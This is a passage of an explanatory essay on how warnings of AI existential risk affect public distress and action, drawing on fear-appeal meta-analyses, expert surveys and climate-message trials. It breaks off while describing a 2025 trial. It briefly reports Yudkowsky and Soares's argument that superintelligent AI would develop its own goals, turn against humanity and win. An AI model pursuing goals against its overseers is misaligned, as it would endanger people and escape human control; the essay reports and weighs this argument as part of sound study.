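# Psychological costs of existential risk messaging and its effects on action

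## Existential risk warnings and the harm they may do

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Scientists and campaigners have warned the public about nuclear war in these terms since the middle of the twentieth century, and more recently about climate change, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). They hope to prompt action, such as a treaty, a law or a change in what companies build. Their warnings may also do harm. People who hear them may lose sleep over a danger they can do little about, and people who spend their careers on the danger may exhaust themselves or lose their judgment.

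A campaigner might want voters in her state to back a law requiring AI companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities before selling them. Her leaflet has room for one main point. She could write that AI may kill everyone, that it may take the reader's job, or that companies should not check their own products. She wants the message that wins the most support, but she would rather not terrify a fourteen-year-old who finds the leaflet at home.

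A researcher puts the chance that AI will end humanity at one in five and has taken a job trying to lower it. People in AI circles use the term p(doom) for this kind of risk estimate, the probability a person gives to an existential catastrophe. He has to do careful technical work for years while believing his estimate, revise it when the evidence changes, and decide whether to have children and whether to pay into a pension.

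### Threat, efficacy and the size of an effect

The campaigner's leaflet would be a fear appeal, a message that describes a threat to persuade people to do what it recommends. A familiar example is a cigarette packet with a photo of a diseased lung and a helpline number for quitting. Psychologists divide the threat, as the writer presents it, into severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the reader). A writer can do little to vary the severity of extinction, so warnings about it differ mainly in how likely and how near they make the danger look, and in what they offer the reader to do.

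Three beliefs affect whether the reader thinks anything can be done. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the threat, which for the leaflet means believing that safety tests would catch dangerous systems. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the recommended action, such as writing to a state senator. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together can reduce the threat, which here means believing that enough letters would get the law passed and that the law would hold. Collective efficacy ought to matter more here than in most health campaigns, because a smoker can lower his own risk of lung cancer but nobody can escape extinction alone. A voter may feel able to write a letter and still doubt that any number of letters would change what the companies do. Psychologists have competing theories of how threat and efficacy combine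 to motivate people.

To measure what a warning does, experimenters usually compare people who read it with people who read something neutral. They often report the gap as a standardised difference, written d:

d = (average of the warned group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by it lets researchers compare a result from a seven-point scale with one from a hundred-point scale. If worry scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and warned readers average 56 while the others average 50, then d is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average warned reader is more worried than about 62% of unwarned readers. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

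An average can hide serious harm to a minority of readers. A gap of six points in average worry could mean that every reader became slightly more worried, or that one in five rose by thirty points while the rest did not change.

### Worry, distress, disorder and burnout

People use "anxiety" to describe several conditions that differ in seriousness and cause. A voter who reads the leaflet, thinks about it twice that week and asks a friend's opinion is worried. Her worry is unpleasant but ordinary, and it may prompt her to write the letter. Distress is more painful and interferes with daily life. For example, a student in distress might watch an interview about extinction, sleep badly for four nights and be unable to follow his lectures, then recover.

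Clinicians diagnose a clinical disorder using criteria that typically require symptoms to persist and either disrupt a person's life or cause marked suffering. For generalised anxiety disorder, American psychiatrists look for excessive, hard-to-control worry on most days for at least six months, with other symptoms such as poor sleep. A woman may well meet that standard if she has dreaded one disaster after another since the spring, including ones caused by AI, and has left her job because she cannot concentrate or sleep.

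Burnout is exhaustion, detachment and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by long strain at work. After three years of seventy-hour weeks, the researcher might dread opening his laptop, stop caring what his colleagues find, and conclude that none of his papers mattered. He would be burned out, but perhaps no more afraid of AI than when he started. These differences affect how to read the evidence, since a pollster who finds that most people in a country worry about AI has learned very little about how many are ill from that worry.

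### Two warnings of extinction

Extinction framing presents AI chiefly as something that could kill everyone, rather than focusing on its other harms. The best-known example is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

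According to its preamble, the statement is brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously. A single sentence that hundreds of people could sign worked well for that purpose. But it is incomplete as a fear appeal because it contains no probability, no account of how extinction would come about, and nothing for an ordinary reader to do.

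In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that sufficiently intelligent machines will develop their own goals, that these goals will conflict with human ones, and that humanity would lose the conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe, and Nate Soares is its president. They conclude that if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every person on Earth will die, and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole. But they also write that "the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has built such a machine yet. The book offers strong response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would work, because not building the machine would prevent the disaster. Readers also need unusually strong collective efficacy, the belief that people can carry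 out the action together, because every company and government would have to hold back.

Warnings of this kind have since reached far larger audiences. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a thread on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). The thread drew more than 170 million views within days, according to an October 2026 essay by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a sceptic (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

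Even people close to the technology can choose whether to use dire language. Two months before Coxon's thread, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that does not mention extinction. They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing it.

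### How far experts disagree about the danger

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. After Kauk excluded the most extreme tenth of the answers, the rest still ranged from 0% to 70%.

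Well-known computer scientists disagree widely about the risk. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). That survey of AI experts attributes part of the disagreement to differences in knowledge of the field, since those least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may raise concern, but it is just as possible that people who are already concerned learn the arguments, and a single survey cannot separate the two.

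Some findings about AI researchers' views appear to conflict because the surveys asked different questions. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed replies from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 and found that only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, while about 11% named malicious use, the most common answer. They see this as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in public debate, and criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters. But a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could consistently name malicious use as the bigger worry. The low ranking in 2024 also doesn't rule out support for restraint now. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured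 slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

The size of the disaster in question also varies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Such a catastrophe would be far worse than any war in history but could still leave most people alive, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

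### Four questions that people run together

Disputes over these warnings mix up whether a warning is true, whether people believe it, whether it leads them to act, and whether it hurts those who hear or spread it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial did so when it stated that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called instead for discussion of "actual risks". Evidence that such talk is unhelpful is not evidence that the danger is unreal, or vice versa. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who accepts that AI already does harm, similarly combines the two claims in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he calls the extinction scenarios absurd and adds that constant attention to them has made matters worse.

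The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* that people don't need to be certain of a danger before taking it seriously. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) sets out the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In the simplest case, a precaution that costs C and fully removes a possible loss of L is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds C ÷ L, and that threshold falls as L grows. Price uses the risk in commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could end the human species.

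The obvious objection is that such a rule would let anyone halt anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in general but answers that the probabilities experts claim for AI are far from tiny. His argument is strong for governments and scientific bodies, which decide what to investigate. It does not follow that every member of the public should be frightened, because these institutions can take a small risk seriously without alarming everyone else.

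A majority of Americans already see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Believing this is different from ranking it high among the problems they care about, which is called salience. A Minnesota truck driver, for example, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern about AI was losing his job. Where people get their beliefs may also be changing. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models and got a median answer of 10%, with nine-tenths of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%, so someone who asks a chatbot may come away thinking that experts agree.

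People can believe a warning and still fail to act on it. Price recounts that the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the contractor Thiokol argued that cold weather made the launch too dangerous. Their managers agreed and formally recommended a delay, but reversed themselves after NASA officials objected, and seven people died. People can also take proposals for action seriously while doubting the warning behind them. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, doubted that AI is on course to cause extinction, but he endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and thought their proposals for global guardrails deserved serious consideration.

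Claims about harm need their own evidence, and critics often supply less of it than they do for their other points. O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that current talk about AI may be alienating the public and keeping people out of the debate. This is plausible, but they surveyed researchers and did not measure its effect on anyone else. Klainerman calls confident predictions that AI will soon outdo mathematicians as irresponsible as predictions of imminent extinction. Part of the objection is that they demoralise the young, but a demoralising prediction can still be correct.

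How much harm is acceptable depends on whether the danger is real and whether readers act on the warning. If the campaigner's leaflet helps pass a law that lowers a real danger, some bad nights among its readers may be acceptable, but if they believe it and do nothing, the bad nights are its only result. Better wording would do little for the researcher, who already believes the warning and acts on it every working day.

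## Deciding whether to use fear: what the fear-appeal studies show

A campaigner's leaflet could fail because readers are indifferent to the danger, or because it frightens them so much that they put it away and try to forget it. A scarier leaflet might persuade the indifferent readers but drive away more of the frightened ones. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure since the 1950s, mostly using health warnings.

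### How people respond to a frightening message

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach reported an experiment in which American high-school students heard lectures on dental hygiene. The students who heard the most frightening lecture improved their habits least, and Janis and Feshbach concluded that strong fear had made them defensive. According to the paper *Appeal to fear in health care*, the two psychologists described people who stopped paying attention, became hostile to the speaker, or avoided the message by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

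Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983, gives more reason to expect warnings to work. In this theory, people's attitudes change most when they judge both the threat and their efficacy to be high, according to a review of fear-appeal theories in *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*.

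Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined this earlier work in the extended parallel process model, which she introduced in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). She wanted to explain why warnings fail as well as why they succeed, so she added a defensive motive that leads people to reject them. She also borrowed the psychologist Howard Leventhal's distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives a fuller account, in which people make two judgments, one after the other.

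A reader first judges the threat. If she thinks it is trivial or unlikely to affect her, she gives the message no more thought and it has no effect. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American health officials urged some 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they did not think the gas endangered them.

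In Witte's model, a reader who finds a threat serious and close becomes frightened and then judges her efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work and whether she could do it. If the message doesn't help her judge this, she relies on what she already believes. When she decides that she can avert the harm, she tries to control the danger, as a sunbather does when he learns about skin cancer and buys sunscreen. When she decides that she can't, she tries to control her fear instead. She may avoid the subject, deny that the danger is real, or conclude that the writer is trying to manipulate her. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

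Witte's critical point is where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. Suppose a reader's confidence in a remedy is 6 out of 10. As her sense of threat rises from 2 to 5, she becomes more likely to act. At 7, she stops trying to reduce the danger and starts managing her fear, and any further increase makes her more defensive. A reader with almost no confidence in the remedy passes the critical point as soon as she takes the threat seriously, while a reader with complete confidence never reaches it.

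These numbers are only an illustration, because the model has no common scale for threat and efficacy. Witte writes that people compare the two "in some subjective manner". This makes the model hard to refute, because whenever a warning fails, a researcher can suppose that the readers' efficacy was too low. But experiments can check one of the model's predictions, that people who doubt the remedy should respond worse to a strong threat than to a weak one.

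### What the average experiment found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues tested a version of this prediction, along with 15 others, in *Appealing to Fear* (2015). This was a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. They kept 127 of 430 papers, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment in which researchers gave one group more frightening content than another, then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

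The average effect was d = 0.29 in the direction the messages recommended. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.22 to 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people shown more fear would score above the other group's median, compared with 50% if the extra fear did nothing. Suppose voters rated the AI testing law on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An effect of this size would raise the average rating by a little under half a point. Few voters would notice that change in themselves, but it could decide a close vote.

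The messages had a much larger effect on fear itself. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the average d was 1.00, which means that about 84% of the group shown more frightening content would report more fear than the median person in the other group. These samples are only part of the full set, so 1.00 and 0.29 are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a typical fear appeal frightens people a good deal more than it persuades them.

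Some kinds of message and some kinds of action went with larger effects.

| Feature of the message or action | Average d | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message gives reasons to think the action works or the reader can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message gives no such reasons | 0.21 | 154 |
| Message stresses both severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Message stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 20 |
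| Message stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
| Message stresses neither | 0.12 | 17 |
| One-time action, such as a vaccination | 0.43 | 82 |
| Repeated action, such as regular exercise | 0.21 | 166 |

Women also responded somewhat more than men. The average effect rose by about 0.03 for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of women in a sample. Tannenbaum and colleagues warn that such comparisons between studies cannot prove a cause. For example, researchers who ask people to get a single vaccination may also use better messages, or recruit more willing people, than researchers who ask them to exercise for years.

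Raising fear from moderate to high brought no measurable gain. In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, people who saw the most frightening version scored 0.05 lower than people who saw the middle one. The interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so the extra fear could still have a modest benefit or do modest harm.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also report "no identified circumstances under which they [fear appeals] backfire", meaning that no category of message, action or audience had an average effect reliably below zero. The lowest average, −0.11, came from messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. With only 18 samples, the confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18.

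But the effects varied widely, and about 85% of the variation between studies reflected real differences in effect rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.45. If those effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them are below zero. So some fear appeals probably do backfire, although this meta-analysis could not identify the conditions under which they do.

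In studies that measured results on the same day, messages that mentioned death, as warnings of extinction do, had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, so by the rule Tannenbaum and colleagues used, the two do not differ. A direct test of the averages points to a difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. But this is one comparison among dozens, and in the few studies that measured results between one day and two weeks later, messages that mentioned death did better.

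### Why another meta-analysis disagreed

Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured what people did. For example, an experiment on skin cancer might give some people a mild account of the disease and others a frightening one. Half of each group would read that sunscreen works well, and half that it does little. Researchers could then see separately whether the frightening account helped people who trusted sunscreen and people who doubted it.

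Only six studies met the standard. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but not when it was low. Raising efficacy had a large effect (d = 0.71), but only on people facing a high threat. Among people with low efficacy, more threat tended to make behaviour worse, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. Witte's model predicts roughly this pattern.

The two teams disagree partly because they counted different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, and people find it easier to say they will do something than to do it. In their data, messages that stressed only the severity of a harm reliably raised intentions, but the effect on behaviour was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

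They also meant different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages that contained an efficacy statement with messages that did not. But a smoker who reads only about lung cancer may respond well because he already knows that quitting would lower his risk. So the average of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements doesn't measure how people respond when they believe that nothing will work. Peters and colleagues looked at experiments that manipulated efficacy, sometimes by casting doubt on the remedy, which is closer to the situation of a voter who suspects that no law could restrain AI companies. They had only six studies, though, so one unusual result could have shifted their estimate a lot.

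A review's conclusions can depend heavily on which experiments it includes. Tannenbaum and colleagues list an antismoking experiment by Wong and Cappella (2009) in which the threat had no effect on smokers' intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81), which fits Witte's model very well. They also list a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux on persuading women to exercise, in which the threat worked best with no efficacy message (1.42) and slightly backfired when the message told women they were capable of exercising (−0.11). Each of the two exercise comparisons involved only 40 women, so the odd result may be chance, but a review of six studies would have few other results to offset it.

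Both meta-analyses suggest that fear works better on people who have reason to think they can do something about the danger, so someone writing a warning has less need to choose between them. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, a study of why such messages work, reports that researchers generally agree that telling people how to cope with a threat is helpful. The dispute is over whether people who are frightened without being told how to cope respond weakly or get worse.

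### Which kind of reassurance helps

An efficacy statement can tell readers that the action works or that they are able to do it. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people to find out which matters. They counted effects on intentions and behaviour but not on attitudes. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they gave reasons to believe that the action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling readers that they could take the action made no measurable difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

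Writers should therefore explain why the action would reduce the danger before reassuring readers that it is easy. The evidence on self-efficacy is thin, though. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one paper that varied information about self-efficacy separately from information about the action, the exercise study with the odd results. Most researchers had changed both at once. A line such as "you can do it" may also be too weak to change what people think of their own abilities.

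In experiments that varied efficacy information within a frightening message, Bigsby and Albarracín found that adding this information raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79, close to the 0.71 that Peters and colleagues had found. The 0.79 figure is based on 19 comparisons and 2,166 people. It suggests that once readers are frightened, a convincing remedy affects their intentions and behaviour more than the fear did.

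Bigsby and Albarracín's data also give some evidence that frightening messages do not generally backfire. In 17 comparisons, the message cast doubt on the recommended action, and readers still moved toward it, with an average effect of 0.23. These studies were few and small, perhaps because, as Bigsby and Albarracín suggest, researchers consider it unethical to persuade people that they are helpless. Albarracín also co-wrote the 2015 meta-analysis, and the later one reuses more than half of its samples, so the two analyses' agreement about the average effect is not independent confirmation.

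Newer research has added many studies but little evidence about behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review from 2024, covered 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study a flipchart with a fear appeal did no better than one without.

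Making a message more threatening may also have little effect on people who are already worried. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which about 370 people read a more or a less threatening article about the virus. The more threatening article slightly raised readers' sense of threat, but average intentions to take precautions were almost identical, at 57.99 and 58.12. This was a weak test because the articles differed only slightly, but it is realistic for writers whose readers have heard the warning before.

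### From lung cancer to extinction

Very few of these studies resemble a campaign for AI regulation. In the 2015 meta-analysis, 202 of the 245 samples with a recorded topic concerned health, and most of the recommended actions protected the person who took them. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, about the same as for health, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06 in 11 comparisons on environmental topics, against 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight. Their analysis left out attitudes, which may explain part of the gap between the two environmental figures. If so, fear about the environment changed what people thought more than what they planned or did. Trials of climate messages, discussed next, test this more directly.

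The participants also differed from voters. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the 145 samples of university students had an average effect of 0.34, while the 45 samples from the general population averaged 0.14. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a campaigner would be unwise to count on the higher figure.

The effect of 0.29 also depends on what the frightened group was compared with. When a study offered several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred people who had received no message, then people who had read something neutral, and only then people who had read a milder warning. In some studies, therefore, the effect includes the benefit of receiving any message about the subject. The campaigner will hand out a leaflet either way, so she needs to know whether a frightening one works better than a calm one that makes an equally good case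 for the law. Most of this research was not designed to test that.

Timing is another difficulty, because researchers measured results on the same day in 194 of the 244 samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues give a delay. Someone who intends to get vaccinated can do it next week, but supporters of a law may have to keep writing, voting and turning up for two years before it passes. Fear appeals had about half the average effect on repeated actions that they had on one-time actions, even when the actions benefited the people taking them.

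The main thing a warning about a collective danger can change may be salience, meaning how high people rank the issue. In *Wages of Fear*, the political theorist McQueen (2018) explains in these terms why climate campaigners are drawn to fear, and also records the objections that using fear is counterproductive and at odds with democratic values. Most Americans already see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, so a campaigner may care less about persuading them that the danger exists than about getting them to rank it higher. The three meta-analyses measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but not salience.

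### When no one can act alone

In 1995, Witte considered how her model would apply to new technologies. She drew on research by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people sort hazards by how much they dread them and how unfamiliar the hazards are. Nuclear accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology rank high on both. Witte proposed that people facing such hazards tend to feel highly threatened and unable to do much, the combination most likely to make them defensive. She offered this as a possible fit between the two theories and did not test it. Advanced AI seems to belong in the same group of hazards.

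She also described what frightened people wanted to know. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear sites, 40% of people wanted to know how the public would be protected in an accident, while 11% wanted information about the risk of one.

The remedy for AI risk is political, and the model doesn't fit political action well. Witte classes angry protest by people who live next to a reactor as a defensive reaction, alongside denial and avoidance. That makes sense if the recommended action is to learn the evacuation route. But if a campaigner wants a law, an angry crowd outside the state capitol may be the result she hoped for, and a researcher who scored the protest as rejection of the message would be counting a success as a failure. Whether the message worked depends on whether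 readers direct their anger at the companies or at the person who wrote the leaflet.

Collective efficacy is also harder to build than the efficacy most health researchers study, because people have to believe several things at once. Suppose a voter deciding whether to write to her senator sees a 50% chance that enough people will write to force a vote, a 40% chance that the law then passes, and a 50% chance that it would stop a dangerous system. Multiplied together, these give the effort a 10% chance of success, and her own letter barely raises the first of the three chances.

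A writer could try to strengthen each of those beliefs separately, for example by reporting how many people have already written, or by describing a dangerous flaw that a safety test caught. It is reasonable to guess from the findings on response efficacy that this would help. But neither Tannenbaum and colleagues nor Bigsby and Albarracín treated collective efficacy as its own category, so their results cannot show how well it would work.

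*Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends Witte's model from individuals to governments. It points out that the US Congress regulated railways, electricity and nuclear power without mastering the engineering. The harms were plain, and regulators seemed able to deal with them. Congress did worse with complex financial derivatives and internet platforms, where the harms were diffuse and the institutions weak. The essay concludes that lawmakers who see AI as a severe threat but have no confidence in their regulatory tools will probably delay or make symbolic gestures. It recommends modest, enforceable measures, such as mandatory reporting, whose visible success would build confidence in larger ones.

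The historical comparison is weak evidence about fear, because lobbying could explain the light regulation of derivatives just as well, and the essay has no measurements of how threatened or capable lawmakers felt. The essay does plausibly explain why many people who fear AI favour a worldwide moratorium: no other immediate measure seems strong enough to work. But people who doubt that governments would cooperate could find Yudkowsky and Soares's book convincing and still do nothing.

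Some people who write about AI risk draw a similar lesson. *Defeatism as disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay, takes the dangers seriously but urges writers to "build rather than foreclose collective action". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that messages centred on existential risk have not mobilised the public for long. Experiments on AI messages can help test this claim.

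### When fear is a reasonable choice

Fear is easiest to justify when the audience underrates a real danger and has the power to reduce it. A state senator who will vote on the testing law may not know that the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. Telling her may frighten her, but she can act on the information that week. A fourteen-year-old who reads the same paragraph has no vote and little influence, so would be frightened without being able to do much about the danger. The campaigner might therefore put the starkest version of her case in a briefing for legislators and leave it out of a leaflet delivered to every household.

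For readers who already take the danger seriously, she should give most of the space to the action. More threat would probably add little, and by Witte's account it could push some of them past the critical point. She should ask for one specific action, such as writing to a named senator before a vote, and explain how the law would reduce the risk and why enough other people are likely to join in. If she cannot honestly explain both, the research gives her little reason to expect that frightening people will help.

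She should also keep the fear moderate. The studies found no added benefit from stronger fear, and graphic scenes of human extinction would probably make readers lose more sleep. Stressing how likely and how near the danger is may persuade people more than dwelling on how terrible it would be, but it also creates a temptation to exaggerate the odds. She can avoid that by giving the range of expert estimates, including the low ones. She will print a leaflet either way, so she should choose the frightening version only if she expects it to bring in enough more letters than a calm explanation of the same law to justify the distress.

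## Choosing the action wanted: what alarm did in climate campaigns

A campaigner may need one message to get people to share a leaflet and a different one to get them to spend an evening writing to a senator. Much of the fear-appeal research averages attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, which can hide cases where a message raises one and lowers another. Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether "doom and gloom" rouses people or demoralises them. Large experiments now suggest that each side is right about some outcomes.

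### A trial in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven climate messages on four outcomes. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 83,927 people completed the online study. The researchers analysed data from the 59,440 participants, from 63 countries, who passed two attention checks and a practice round of the final task.

Each participant was randomly assigned one of the eleven messages or a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Behavioural scientists had proposed the messages, which ranged from a single statement about scientific consensus to a letter-writing exercise. The alarming one presented facts and pictures of climate damage in the style of a grim magazine article. It told readers who feared melting glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" within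 a young adult's lifetime.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with four beliefs, such as that climate change is a global emergency, and with nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy.

The last outcome was a deliberately tedious task, because the researchers wanted an action that took effort. Participants saw a page of 60 numbers and had to pick out every one with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. Each page they finished paid for one real tree, up to eight, and they could stop whenever they liked.

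### More sharing, fewer trees

The alarming text raised sharing by 12.1% compared with the Dickens passage, more than any other message. The researchers estimated a 94% chance that the true figure was between 9.8% and 14.6%. Even people who mostly doubted climate change became more willing to share.

The message did worse on the outcomes that matter more to a campaign for a law. Among people who started with low to moderate belief in climate change (up to about 65 on the 100-point scale), it reduced support for climate policies. It and three other messages also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and none of the eleven increased that number on average.

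Other messages raised belief and policy support the most. Describing recent disasters in the participant's own region raised belief by 2.3 points, and writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult raised policy support by 2.6 points. These gains were small. Policy scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the letter had an effect of roughly d = 0.13, less than half the average of 0.29 in the main fear-appeal meta-analysis. However, scores had little room to rise, since belief already averaged 85.7 and policy support 72.2.

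The results of the tree task may overstate the harm that alarm does. The task came near the end of a fifteen-minute survey, and the messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so some people may have run out of time or patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent on each message, some of the negative effects remained, and five of the other messages increased planting. The adjustment is imperfect because people who spend longer on a message may already be more motivated.

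The researchers also suggest that vivid accounts of climate damage made planting a few trees look futile. If so, part of the problem was that the remedy was tiny compared with the danger. A frightening leaflet promoting a national law might avoid this problem, but this trial did not test that.

Sharing is a poor guide to the other outcomes. For example, the view count of Jacob Coxon's thread about AI does not show how many readers came to support regulation or how many the thread put off.

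### How the alarming text divided readers

In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 51,224 participants in 60 of the countries. They split each country's sample at its political midpoint, so "conservative" here means the more conservative half of a country's participants. The table shows their results for policy support and tree planting. A dash means there was no statistically detectable change in either half.

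| What participants read or did | Policy support | Trees planted |
|---|---|---|
| Read an alarming account of climate damage | Conservatives down | Both down |
| Read about disasters in their region and wrote about the effects on their community | Liberals up | Both down |
| Wrote a letter to a child to read as an adult | Both up | Both down |
| Wrote a letter to themselves from the year 2030 | Both up | Conservatives down |
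| Read about cases where collective action worked | Both up | Conservatives down |
| Read a flier inviting them to join others in cutting emissions | – | Both down |
| Read that more and more people are taking action | – | – |
| Learned how many compatriots call climate change an emergency | – | Conservatives down |
| Read that climate change threatens their national way of life | Liberals up | Conservatives down |
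| Read a short patriotic appeal for clean energy | – | – |
| Read that 99% of climate scientists agree on the cause | – | Liberals up |

The alarming text was the only message that lowered either half's support for climate policy. It did not detectably change either half's belief in climate change. The evidence that it affected conservatives and liberals differently is not strong. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirty, and the researchers made eleven such comparisons. The loss of support among people with weaker belief in climate change is consistent with such a difference, but it comes from the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

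Reading about successful collective action raised policy support in both halves. Participants learned how countries had acted together to restore the ozone layer, and how protests in the American Midwest had pressed five governors to build a charging network for electric cars. The flier that only invited people to join in raised support in neither half, so evidence that joint action has worked before may persuade people more than an appeal to take part. This result is the most relevant to collective efficacy, although the trial did not measure collective efficacy directly.

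People may also act without sharing the campaigner's view of the danger. Among those who read only Dickens, conservatives believed in climate change less than liberals (74.2 against 80.7) but planted about as many trees (5.09 against 5.02). A campaigner for an AI testing law might likewise recruit voters who think talk of extinction is absurd but want the tests for other reasons.

### Imagining a disaster that people could prevent

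Fear did better in an American trial by Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which tested 17 strategies on 7,624 adults. Participants said whether they intended to do more or less of twelve things, such as flying, eating vegan meals and contacting their representatives. They also rated how much each change would help if many people made it, and how willing they were to share news headlines and petitions.

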